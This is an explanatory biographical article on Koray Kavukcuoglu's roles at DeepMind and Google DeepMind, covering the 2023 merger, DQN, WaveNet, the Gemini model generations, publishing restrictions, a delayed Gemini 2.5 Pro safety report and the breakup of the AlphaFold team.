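# Koray Kavukcuoglu's role in the Google Brain–DeepMind merger and as Google DeepMind's chief technology officer

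## The 2023 merger and the post it gave Kavukcuoglu

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a Turkish-born computer scientist who has run Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, since August 2026. Google formed the laboratory on 20 April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, the deep learning team in its research division. Deep learning uses large amounts of data to train large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Kavukcuoglu was then DeepMind's vice president of research. He later became chief technology officer of the merged laboratory, and in June 2025 he also became Google's chief AI architect, responsible for getting its AI models into its products.

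### DeepMind and Google Brain

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it for roughly $500 million in January 2014, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. The laboratory became known for its research on AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go; AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself; and AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins. People at Google typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in the company's products, Alba and Love (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*. Albergotti (2025) later described it as a "largely autonomous research arm" in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*.

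DeepMind's managers wanted more autonomy. They proposed a partial spin-out or a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021 after two years, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Singh (2021) summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* added that DeepMind had by then supplied Google with speech software and features for Android phones, which brought in revenue after an initial period with none. Because Google owned DeepMind and was already using some of its work, DeepMind's independence rested mostly on custom and distance.

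Google Brain worked mainly in Silicon Valley, as part of Google Research. It developed the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, and Gizmodo also credited the team with Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI, a rival in San Francisco, built ChatGPT on the transformer, as The Next Web pointed out, and released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google regarded such tools as a "code red" threat to its search business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). Google was already developing its own chatbot. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in 2025 that the company would probably have launched it a few months later, but that it "still had a lot of issues", as quoted by Goldman.

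Google started pulling DeepMind closer before it announced the merger. In February 2023 Alphabet told investors that it would count the laboratory among its corporate costs instead of its "Other Bets", the investments with less immediate impact on the business. It explained that other parts of the company were now using DeepMind's technology. The merger followed in April, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. In announcing it, Pichai wrote about the pace of progress and about putting Google's computing power behind one team, and Hassabis wrote about speed and simpler decisions. Neither mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI, but reporters, including Alba and Love, called the merger an attempt to keep from falling behind, which seems very likely given the dates.

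### From aerospace engineering to DQN

Before moving into AI, Kavukcuoglu took two degrees in aerospace engineering at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, the second in 2003, and spent about four years as a research and development engineer at Roketsan, a Turkish defence company, according to *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*, a profile in the community newspaper T-VINE. He then did a doctorate in computer science at New York University, which Cengiz's *Koray Kavukcuoglu* dates to 2005–2010. His supervisor was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and he studied how a network can learn visual features for recognising objects from unlabelled images. After working at NEC Laboratories America, he joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012, two years before Google bought it. He founded its deep learning team, and his official Google biography, *Koray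 Kavukcuoglu*, highlights that team's work on DQN and WaveNet.

DQN, short for deep Q-network, learned to play Atari video games from only the screen image, the score and the list of available moves. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. The network takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to small grey images, and outputs a number called a Q-value for each possible move. The Q-value estimates the total points still to come if the player makes that move now, with later points counting for less. The program usually picks the move with the highest Q-value, but occasionally picks one at random so that it keeps trying new things.

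After each move the program has slightly better information than before, because it has seen what the move earned. It can form a new target for its estimate:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state of the game, and the maximum runs over every move a′ possible from s′. The factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its old estimate and this target.

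Earlier attempts to combine this method with neural networks had tended to become unstable, partly because successive frames look nearly alike and partly because the network's current behaviour affects its later training data. If it usually moves left, for example, it trains mostly on the left-hand side of the screen. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stores its recent experience, up to a million frames in the first version, and trains on random samples from it. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance fell severely when the researchers switched replay off.

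In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested the method on seven games without changing the network between them. It beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), also by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, extended the test to 49 games. DQN beat the best existing reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them, and on 29 it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. In Breakout, it learned to tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. Games that require longer plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge, were still a major challenge.

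The 2015 paper lists Kavukcuoglu as one of three researchers who contributed equally, and credits him with helping to conceive the method, develop and test the algorithms, manage the project and write the paper.

### WaveNet, from prototype to product

*WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that generates speech. Most systems of the time joined fragments of an actor's recordings, which could sound unnatural and made a voice hard to change. The network instead generated the sound wave one sample at a time, at 16,000 samples per second of audio, predicting each sample from all the samples before it. Kavukcuoglu was the last of the paper's nine authors, a place that in this field usually goes to a senior researcher. Another author, Heiga Zen, worked for Google, not DeepMind.

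Generating audio one sample at a time produced good speech but was far too slow to use. The network can process a whole recording in parallel during training, because the recording already exists, but when generating speech it has to finish each sample before starting the next. In *Parallel WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the original design at 172 samples a second on a graphics processor. By then they wanted 24,000 samples for each second of sound, so one second of speech would have taken well over two minutes to compute. An earlier attempt to reach real-time speed had used a much smaller network, and the quality suffered badly.

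They solved this by training a second network to imitate the first. The second network, the "student", turns random noise into a complete stretch of audio, generating all the samples at once. The original WaveNet, the "teacher", then calculates how probable each sample is, and training adjusts the student until its output distribution matches the teacher's. Van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin (2017) explained in *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet* that the student's speech came out as a whisper unless training also included a term that rewarded the right amount of energy in the sound.

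The student produced more than 500,000 samples a second, over 20 times faster than real time. Listeners gave both networks the same average score for naturalness, 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for the best system of another kind and 4.667 for recorded human speech. In October 2017 Google put the fast version into Google Assistant for US English and Japanese. Van den Oord and Walters (2017) reported in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* that this version needed 50 milliseconds of computing per second of speech and was 1,000 times faster than the original, which implies that the original needed about 50 seconds. In a later retrospective, *WaveNet*, Google DeepMind said early versions took "hours". That fits neither of the 2017 figures, though it may refer to cruder code than the researchers timed.

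WaveNet went from research to product in a little over twelve months. Van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin credited joint work by DeepMind's applied team and Google's speech team, and said the engineering took at least as much effort as the research. Kavukcuoglu was sixth of 22 authors on the paper about the faster network. In 2026, Pichai wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu had "led the way" on WaveNet and DQN. Both were the work of large groups, and the papers do not show that Kavukcuoglu personally ran WaveNet's move into Google Assistant.

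Still, DeepMind had shown six years before the merger that it could improve Google's products, by giving Google's existing assistant a better voice. A general chatbot to compete with ChatGPT was a much larger undertaking, and in 2023 Google had two laboratories with a claim to build it.

### The announcements of 20 April 2023

Pichai and Hassabis each wrote to employees that day. Google published Pichai's note, and Google DeepMind (2023) published Hassabis's. In the two notes, they announced new or expanded roles for six people. The earlier titles below come partly from press reports, including SiliconANGLE (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Google forms new AI research unit, Google DeepMind* (2023).

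| Person | Before the merger | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google's AI and research work; co-founder of Google Brain | Chief scientist of Google, serving both Google Research and Google DeepMind and reporting to Pichai |
| James Manyika | Google's senior vice president for technology and society | The same, and also head of what remained of Google Research |
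| Eli Collins | Vice president of product at Google Research | Vice president of product at Google DeepMind |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Lead of Google Brain | Member of Google DeepMind's research leadership, reporting to Kavukcuoglu |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Vice president of research at DeepMind | Head of the research leadership; leader of a new Scientific Board |

Pichai called Dean's post an "elevated role", but two unnamed people told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. If they were right, DeepMind's people were in charge of research in the new laboratory, with Hassabis at the top, Kavukcuoglu under him, and the former head of Google Brain below them both.

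Pichai wrote that Dean would head the most critical technical projects. The first and largest was a series of "powerful, multimodal AI models", which handle images and sound as well as text and later became Gemini. Pichai did not mention Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis did, but gave him no specific part in the new models.

Neither man credited him with bringing about the merger. Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had worked "to coordinate our efforts over recent months". Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's head of research, may well have had a say in private, but the evidence is firm only for the job the merger gave him. That job was a bigger version of one he already knew. In 2022, when he became a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, his title was already vice president of research and technology, and the academy's *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng* praised the managerial skills he brought to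 running "a large and very successful research organisation". After the merger, Google Brain's leader also reported to him.

The Scientific Board was the only entirely new part of Kavukcuoglu's post. Hassabis wanted it to oversee the laboratory's research progress and direction, with members from across the merged groups. He, Kavukcuoglu, Dean, Ghahramani and Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, were to choose the members within days. On paper, this gave Kavukcuoglu a say over the direction of research beyond his own reporting line. It is unclear how much he used it. The official biography Google published while he was chief technology officer doesn't mention the board, and neither does the August 2026 announcement of his promotion, in which Pichai and Hassabis reviewed his career. Both are short texts about his posts and best-known research, so the omission doesn't show whether the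 board ever did much.

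## Chief technology officer and the technical direction of Gemini, 2023 to 2025

Kavukcuoglu became chief technology officer (CTO) of Google DeepMind between autumn 2023 and May 2024. The merger announcement had given him duties but no title. He was still vice president of research and technology when the Royal Academy of Engineering interviewed him ahead of the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Google listed him as CTO by the time of its developer conference in May 2024.

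In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would bring together all its work on building AI models in Google DeepMind, including the work Google Research had kept after the merger. He wanted the work that needed the most computing power in one place, with a single point of contact for product teams that wanted to use the models. Some of the responsible AI teams moved too. The memo doesn't mention Kavukcuoglu or a CTO, but the change expanded the CTO's responsibilities.

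Google's biography of Kavukcuoglu describes his job as leading the development of the laboratory's generative models and their integration into Google's products. This description covers two posts, because product integration became a formal part of his work when he was appointed chief AI architect in June 2025. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), he remained CTO under Hassabis, reported to Pichai in the new post, and was to move from London to California.

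### Who gets credit for Gemini

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models by Google's Gemini Team, lists Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu as "Program Leads", responsible for the organisational side of the project. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher, were the "Overall Technical Leads", responsible for its technical direction. Leads for text, vision, audio, data, safety, computing infrastructure and other areas worked under them.

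So one technical leader came from each of the merged laboratories, while both programme leads came from DeepMind. Dean may have given up managing large teams, as Alba and Love's sources claimed, but he still had a central role in the model.

Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer at Google, isn't among the overall leads. He had left for a start-up and didn't return until 2024. The first Gemini models still used some of his earlier research, including multi-query attention, which makes transformers more efficient to run.

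*Gemini 2.5* (2025), also by the Gemini Team, is much less informative about credit. It lists contributors, including Kavukcuoglu, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, in random order and without roles, and puts the whole effort at more than 3,000 people.

Kavukcuoglu was therefore one of two executives who ran the Gemini programme during its first generation, but he was not its technical lead. He may have had more say over technical choices once he was CTO. OODA Loop, a technology news site, credited him with leading the development of Gemini 3, but its short press notice doesn't make clear whether he directed the research or only ran the project.

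### Gemini 1.0: text, images and sound in one network

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a sequence, where a token is a small unit such as a word or part of a word. Developers commonly made these models handle pictures by training them on text first and attaching a vision component afterwards. The Gemini Team instead trained its models on text, images, audio and video together from the start.

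To do this, the team had to convert every kind of material into a form that could go in the same sequence. A video becomes a series of still frames placed among the words. For sound, the network receives numerical features from a speech model instead of a transcript, so it can pick up nuances that a transcript would lose. Because everything arrives in one sequence, the network can learn how a chart relates to the paragraph beside it, or a voice to a face. It can also produce images by generating image tokens the same way it generates words.

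In one demonstration, the team gave Gemini a photograph of a physics problem about a skier, with a student's handwritten solution. The model read the handwriting, found the step where the student had gone wrong and worked out the correct answer.

Google announced the models in December 2023, in three sizes. The largest, Ultra, set new records on 30 of the 32 benchmarks (standard tests) that the team reported. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 90.04%, against 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for the best earlier model. The tiny margin over the experts depended on how the team ran the test. For each question, the model generated several lines of reasoning, for example 8 or 32, and gave the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it gave a single direct answer. The method is legitimate, but an ordinary chatbot user would have got only one attempt.

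### Gemini 1.5: mixture-of-experts and long context

Gemini 1.5 arrived in early 2024, around the time that Kavukcuoglu changed posts. It brought in a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all of the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many smaller networks, called experts, side by side. For each token x, a small "router" scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs:

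y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. The model doesn't run the other experts on that token, so Google can increase its capacity by adding experts without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer. The router learns its choices during training, so the experts needn't correspond to subjects that a person would recognise.

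Both of the merged laboratories had worked on this idea. *Outrageously large neural networks*, a 2017 paper that Shazeer and Dean helped write, introduced the modern version. Kavukcuoglu and Vinyals, with 24 others, wrote *Unified scaling laws for routed language models*, a 2022 study of how such networks improve with size. The *Gemini 2.5* report cites both papers. Kavukcuoglu was also a senior author on Gopher, DeepMind's large language model of 2021. He knew this research at first hand, although the first Gemini report credits him only with organising the work.

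The context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, grew from 32,000 tokens in Gemini 1.0 to as many as 2 million in Gemini 1.5 Pro. Users could now give the model an entire codebase or a long novel and ask about any part of it. With a shorter window, another program has to choose excerpts first and may leave out the relevant passage.

### Gemini 2.0: tools and agents

Gemini 2.0, first released in December 2024, was Google's first model family trained to call tools such as Google Search as part of its normal operation. Without tools, a language model is limited to information from its training data and can only output tokens.

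A tool call works in a loop. The model receives a description of the available tools. To use one, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of the search tool and a query. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. The model then either answers or makes another request. An agent is a model that repeats this loop many times to complete a longer task, such as fixing a bug in a program.

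Kavukcuoglu wrote Google's February 2025 post *Gemini 2.0 is now available to everyone*. He continued to discuss agents after he left the CTO post, saying in a 2026 interview with Google that the company increasingly thought of Gemini as an agent and not a chatbot, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*.

### Gemini 2.5: reasoning before answering

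Earlier Gemini models began answering a question immediately. This limited how much computation they could use to answer it, because a model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token it produces. Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, could first generate reasoning at length, using tens of thousands of passes through the network before it replied. Google had tried this in an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 in December 2024.

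The team taught the models to do this with reinforcement learning, the same broad method that Kavukcuoglu's group had used for DQN. Some rewards come from checks that a computer can make with certainty, such as whether a program passes its tests, and others come from a model that grades the output. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that earned a reward. The model determines how long it thinks, but developers can set a limit to save time and money.

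Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, compared with 30.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, the score rose from 16.9% to 82.2%. Thinking doesn't account for all of the improvement, since the team had also changed the network's design and added more and better code to the training data. In an experiment that varied only the thinking limit, accuracy on mathematics, science and programming tests rose substantially as the limit increased.

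Google trained Gemini 2.5 on its own TPU chips, in pods of 8,960 spread over several data centres. Hardware faults interrupted the run several times an hour. With older software, the whole run might have waited ten minutes or more each time for healthy machines. The new system lost only tens of seconds after each fault and continued with fewer chips at about 97% of full speed.

Chips can also return wrong numbers without an error message. The system looked for suspicious results, immediately repeated the steps that produced them and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of the repeats exposed a hardware fault. Results like these depended on close cooperation between model researchers and the people who ran Google's machines, so the organisational work that the first report credits to Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu was an important part of building Gemini.

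### Gemini 3: a launch across Google's products

In November 2025, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 3 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. They called it "another big step on the path toward AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. They also described Gemini 3 as the best model in the world for understanding several kinds of material together, and as Google's strongest yet for agents and for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it.

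Gemini 3 built on the methods of the earlier generations. It had an enhanced reasoning mode, Deep Think, and could build small interactive applications in response to a search query. Google put Gemini 3 Pro into a range of its products on the day of the announcement. According to OODA Loop, the model impressed rivals, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded by announcing a "code red" to get ChatGPT improved. Three years earlier, ChatGPT had caused the same alarm at Google.

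### Benchmarks and users

Around the launch, Kavukcuoglu spoke with his colleague Logan Kilpatrick on Google's own podcast about how the company was building Gemini. The summary in Google's *Be in the know of what's next* mentions the role of benchmarks "in pushing new frontiers". On this view, a benchmark is mainly a target for researchers, who need a harder one once models do well on it. To help steer its research on long context, for example, the Gemini Team made its internal tests harder.

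Two years earlier, Kavukcuoglu had told the Royal Academy of Engineering in an interview that evaluations allow developers to "bake safety into the development process", but that no single organisation knows enough to design them all. He wanted companies, governments and the public to compare their understanding of the risks, and he hoped that the summit's discussions would lead to new evaluations.

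A benchmark score can also be a misleading target. While testing its first models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, the Gemini Team tried a hundred extra training steps on text from websites linked to the test. With this training, Ultra scored 96.0% on one version of the test, compared with 92.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4. So little extra training is unlikely to have made the model much better at anything else. The team chose to report results only from a version of the test that it had cleaned of leaked material.

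The podcast also covered three areas where Gemini needed work: instruction following, tool calls and internationalisation. Instruction following means doing what the user asked, including details such as length and format. All three matter more in a product than in a typical exam. A model can interpret a question correctly and still be useless if it sends the wrong date to a calendar or replies in English to someone who wrote in Hindi.

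Google had a strong commercial reason to care about this. By mid-2025 its models generated AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for more than 1.5 billion people a month, and the Gemini app had 400 million users. In the *Gemini 2.5* report, the team described a "strategic shift" towards practical value for users. The team had made large gains in Indian languages and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, including how reliably the model answered in the language requested.

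The team also had ratings from LMArena, a public website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 122 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the newer model about two times in three. Votes reflect qualities that an exam misses, but people can also vote for an answer because it sounds good.

### Building AGI through products

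Google called the podcast episode "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI", and the Gemini 3 announcement presented a step towards AGI and a product launch as the same event. A reasonable argument for tying them together is that people bring a model far more varied problems than any test designer could invent, and their complaints show where it fails. For example, expectations changed as Google released AI Overviews and its conversational search, AI Mode, to the public, and the team extended its work on factual accuracy from answering out of given documents to finding and checking information. The ability to search, read the results and search again is useful to almost any agent.

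But users can only expose failures in tasks they already try with a model, and AGI may depend on ideas that no current product needs. The reasoning in Gemini 2.5 is some evidence for this doubt, because it relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had developed on video games long before it had a chatbot. Many of the rewards came from automatic checks that required no users. Products also compete with long-term research for people and computing power. This had already caused some tension in the laboratory. Reuters reported that Hassabis had pursued a wider range of research than rivals and had resisted some projects that might have earned Alphabet money, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

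Kavukcuoglu has partly conceded the point. Soon after the launch, he told the Financial Times that nobody yet had a recipe for AGI and that it remained a research goal, according to Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities*. He had told the academy much the same in 2023, when he called building AI "an exploratory process" with no recipe to follow. If he is right, feedback from products is a sensible guide for a company with billions of users, but Google also has good reason to keep funding research that no product requires.

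## How the balance between research and products moved, 2024 to mid-2026

Between April 2024 and June 2025 Google reorganised its AI work three times, each time moving the people who built its models closer to those who built its products. Meanwhile, journalists reported that Google DeepMind was taking longer to publish research and releasing models faster. By mid-2026 Google DeepMind had also broken up its most famous scientific team.

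### The 2024 reorganisations

In February 2024 Google stopped the Gemini app from generating pictures of people. Users who asked for historical scenes had been getting results such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had adjusted the app to show a range of people but did not account for requests where that made no sense.

In his April 2024 memo, Pichai brought all model building into Google DeepMind. He also moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams, whose job was to catch such problems, into the laboratory so that they would be closer to the people building the models. He had recently moved other responsibility teams into Google's central Trust and Safety group. Google was also standardising launch requirements for AI features and spending more on "red team" testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The memo doesn't mention the image failure,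 but Pichai's wish for responses that are "accurate and responsive to our users' prompts" reads like an answer to it.

Google Research kept its work on computing systems (including quantum computers), the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. Google therefore continued long-term computer science research, but outside the laboratory that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu ran.

Two months later Bloomberg published a story titled *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (Bloomberg Law, 2024). It opened with another troubled launch in May, when AI Overviews began giving some users embarrassing suggestions. Bloomberg had interviewed about two dozen Google employees, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. Some researchers were frustrated by guidelines that they felt had come down from above. Two of those interviewed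 said that the pressure was causing fatigue, and that Gemini's repeated problems made it worse.

Hassabis told Bloomberg that he was learning more about launching products, while Google's product teams were learning to work with a technology that could behave strangely. He called it "an interesting learning curve for all of us".

In October 2024 Google moved the Gemini app's team into Google DeepMind, under Hassabis (Pichai, 2024, *The AI opportunity*). Google DeepMind already built the Gemini models, but the app had belonged to the division that also ran Search, advertising and maps. Pichai expected the move to bring new models to the app faster, get users' reactions to the researchers sooner, and make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves. It strongly affects a chatbot's tone, its refusals and its handling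 of vague requests, so it helps if the people doing this work can see what users complain about.

Six months later, Google made Josh Woodward the app's new head. He had run Google Labs, where he oversaw NotebookLM, a popular tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations.

### The chief AI architect

Albergotti reported that by mid-2025 Google had some of the best models available, but its products were lagging behind them. Alphabet expected to spend $75 billion on AI-related capital projects that year, and Babu and Cai of Reuters described pressure from investors to show a financial return.

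In a memo of 11 June 2025, Pichai wrote that products had to evolve as quickly as the models did. To help achieve this, he created the post of chief AI architect for Kavukcuoglu and made him a senior vice president. He wanted Kavukcuoglu to speed up how Google brought models into products, with "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency".

Kavukcuoglu now reported to Hassabis as his deputy on technical matters and, in his other post, directly to Pichai. He was in charge of both supplying the models and getting the rest of Google to use them.

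Kavukcuoglu's move to California put him at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Nolan (August 2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that one DeepMind engineer thought Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. The 2025 appointment fits that description, though the engineer may not have had it in mind. Google denied that power was moving to Mountain View.

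Kavukcuoglu had been doing part of the job informally for months. He worked with product leaders to find uses for the models, and briefed people around the company on what future models would probably be able to do. Product teams couldn't build a feature on an ability that no model yet had, but if they waited for the finished model, their product would come out late. A team that expected models to become reliable at using other software could, for example, start designing a travel-booking feature before the model was ready.

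Kavukcuoglu described his role in November 2025, in the Google podcast that accompanied Gemini 3. According to the translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *How can Gemini turn the tide?* (2025), he said his group were technology developers, not product experts, who were to give every Google product the latest models and then work with each product team on how to use them. He saw no conflict between his two posts because he believed AGI would be reached through products.

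Product teams also influenced the models. Kavukcuoglu said that the team behind Antigravity, Google's tool for programmers, and the teams working on AI in Search had given important feedback in the last two or three weeks before Gemini 3 came out. According to Wallstreetcn, Google had previously worked more in sequence, with researchers training a model, engineers deploying it, product teams designing around it and safety staff checking it near the end. With Gemini 3 these groups worked in parallel, and product managers joined at the start of training.

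### Limits on publishing

Google DeepMind had built its scientific reputation on published research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder, with stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former research scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead.

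The new rules included a six-month embargo on work that the company considered strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Managers blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that these included papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with its competitors. Researchers also said that the laboratory had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reported that it did so to avoid seeming hostile.

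One scientist called a ban on publishing a "career killer", because researchers depend on papers to show other employers and universities what they can do. The rules directly led some researchers to leave. A current researcher told the Financial Times they couldn't imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper today.

That example also shows why Google changed course, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer. A six-month delay seems a small sacrifice to avoid a repeat, particularly in a field where six months is a long time. Blocking papers because they make Gemini look bad is harder to defend. Such papers give away no invention, and customers and other researchers can learn something useful from them about a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

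Google DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traced the new direction to the 2023 merger and reported that teams working on commercial Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up developing AI for science, feared that Google would release projects like AlphaFold less readily. But the restrictions the scientists described mostly concerned Gemini and its competitors, and a paper on proteins would reveal little about either. The laboratory's new priorities did harm AlphaFold a year later, but through staffing.

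### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the omission on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer technical report followed in late June.

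At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies. It promised to safety-test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators where appropriate, and to be open about the testing and any government involvement in it. On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking these promises. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers had signed it. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as the UK Parliament.

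Google said it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But TIME reported that Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it to the public. Other outside testers included the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, had offered a different defence in April. She said the March version was an "experimental" release, meant to collect feedback from a limited group. She added that Google had already run its safety tests and would publish a model card when the finished version came out. Yet days earlier the company had given the model to all users of the free Gemini app, saying it wanted more people to have it "asap". The letter's signatories replied that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet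 can use it.

The signatories had a much stronger argument on this point, because a release to hundreds of millions of people is not a limited trial, whatever the company calls it. It is less clear that Google broke the terms of the pledge, because the passages quoted in the letter set no deadline for publishing results. The signatories asked for a deadline, along with the names of the testers and the dates of their work for every future model.

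Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, which came out in July. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had picked Google because it was nearby. The episode is therefore better evidence of competition's effect on the industry than of a problem specific to Google DeepMind. Still, Pichai had moved safety staff closer to the model builders a year earlier to make responsibilities clearer, but this didn't ensure that a safety report came out with the model.

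### The AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, citing its analysis of recent job moves and people familiar with the matter. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper had shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold. Most of the original authors had changed jobs within the company over the previous year, and almost a quarter of the laboratory's full-time authors had left, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Jumper had announced in June that he was joining the rival AI company Anthropic.

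Google DeepMind confirmed the internal moves. Some of the researchers had moved to Gemini projects, and others to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had joined Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to discover drugs.

Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads the laboratory's AI for Science team, defended the change. For nine years his team had organised its work around "grand challenges" with concrete goals, such as predicting protein structures. Now, he said, "the strategy has evolved", and the laboratory was also building Gemini-based systems to help scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their work. If such systems succeed, they could contribute to far more discoveries than a team of specialists working on one problem. They would also be useful to Google outside science, because the same abilities would make Gemini better at other long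 tasks.

The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* called the restructuring a sharp turn away from the strategy that had made the laboratory famous. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* took a calmer view, noting that AlphaFold had made more than 200 million predictions and largely done what its creators built it to do, and that researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work.

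It is normal to disband a team that has finished its task, and several of the new assignments were clearly scientific. A greater concern is whether the laboratory will start another project like AlphaFold, which took years of work on a single problem with no obvious product at the end. Kohli's remarks suggest that the laboratory would now try Gemini first.

### The case for the change

Hassabis has defended the new pace as a return to the laboratory's origins. He said on the 20VC podcast in April 2026 that the laboratory had needed to recover its "startup or entrepreneurial roots and be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly" (quoted in The Next Web, *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, 2026). He also credited the merger with giving DeepMind's researchers computing power on a scale they had lacked.

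The argument about computing power is strong, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, and two laboratories that share a company's chips will each train a weaker model than one laboratory could. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital projects in 2025, well above the figure it had expected in June, but short supply still limited how fast it could expand, so every chip used for Gemini was unavailable to other projects. The concentration that Hassabis praised and the unequal access to resources that ITdaily reported were therefore largely the same policy.

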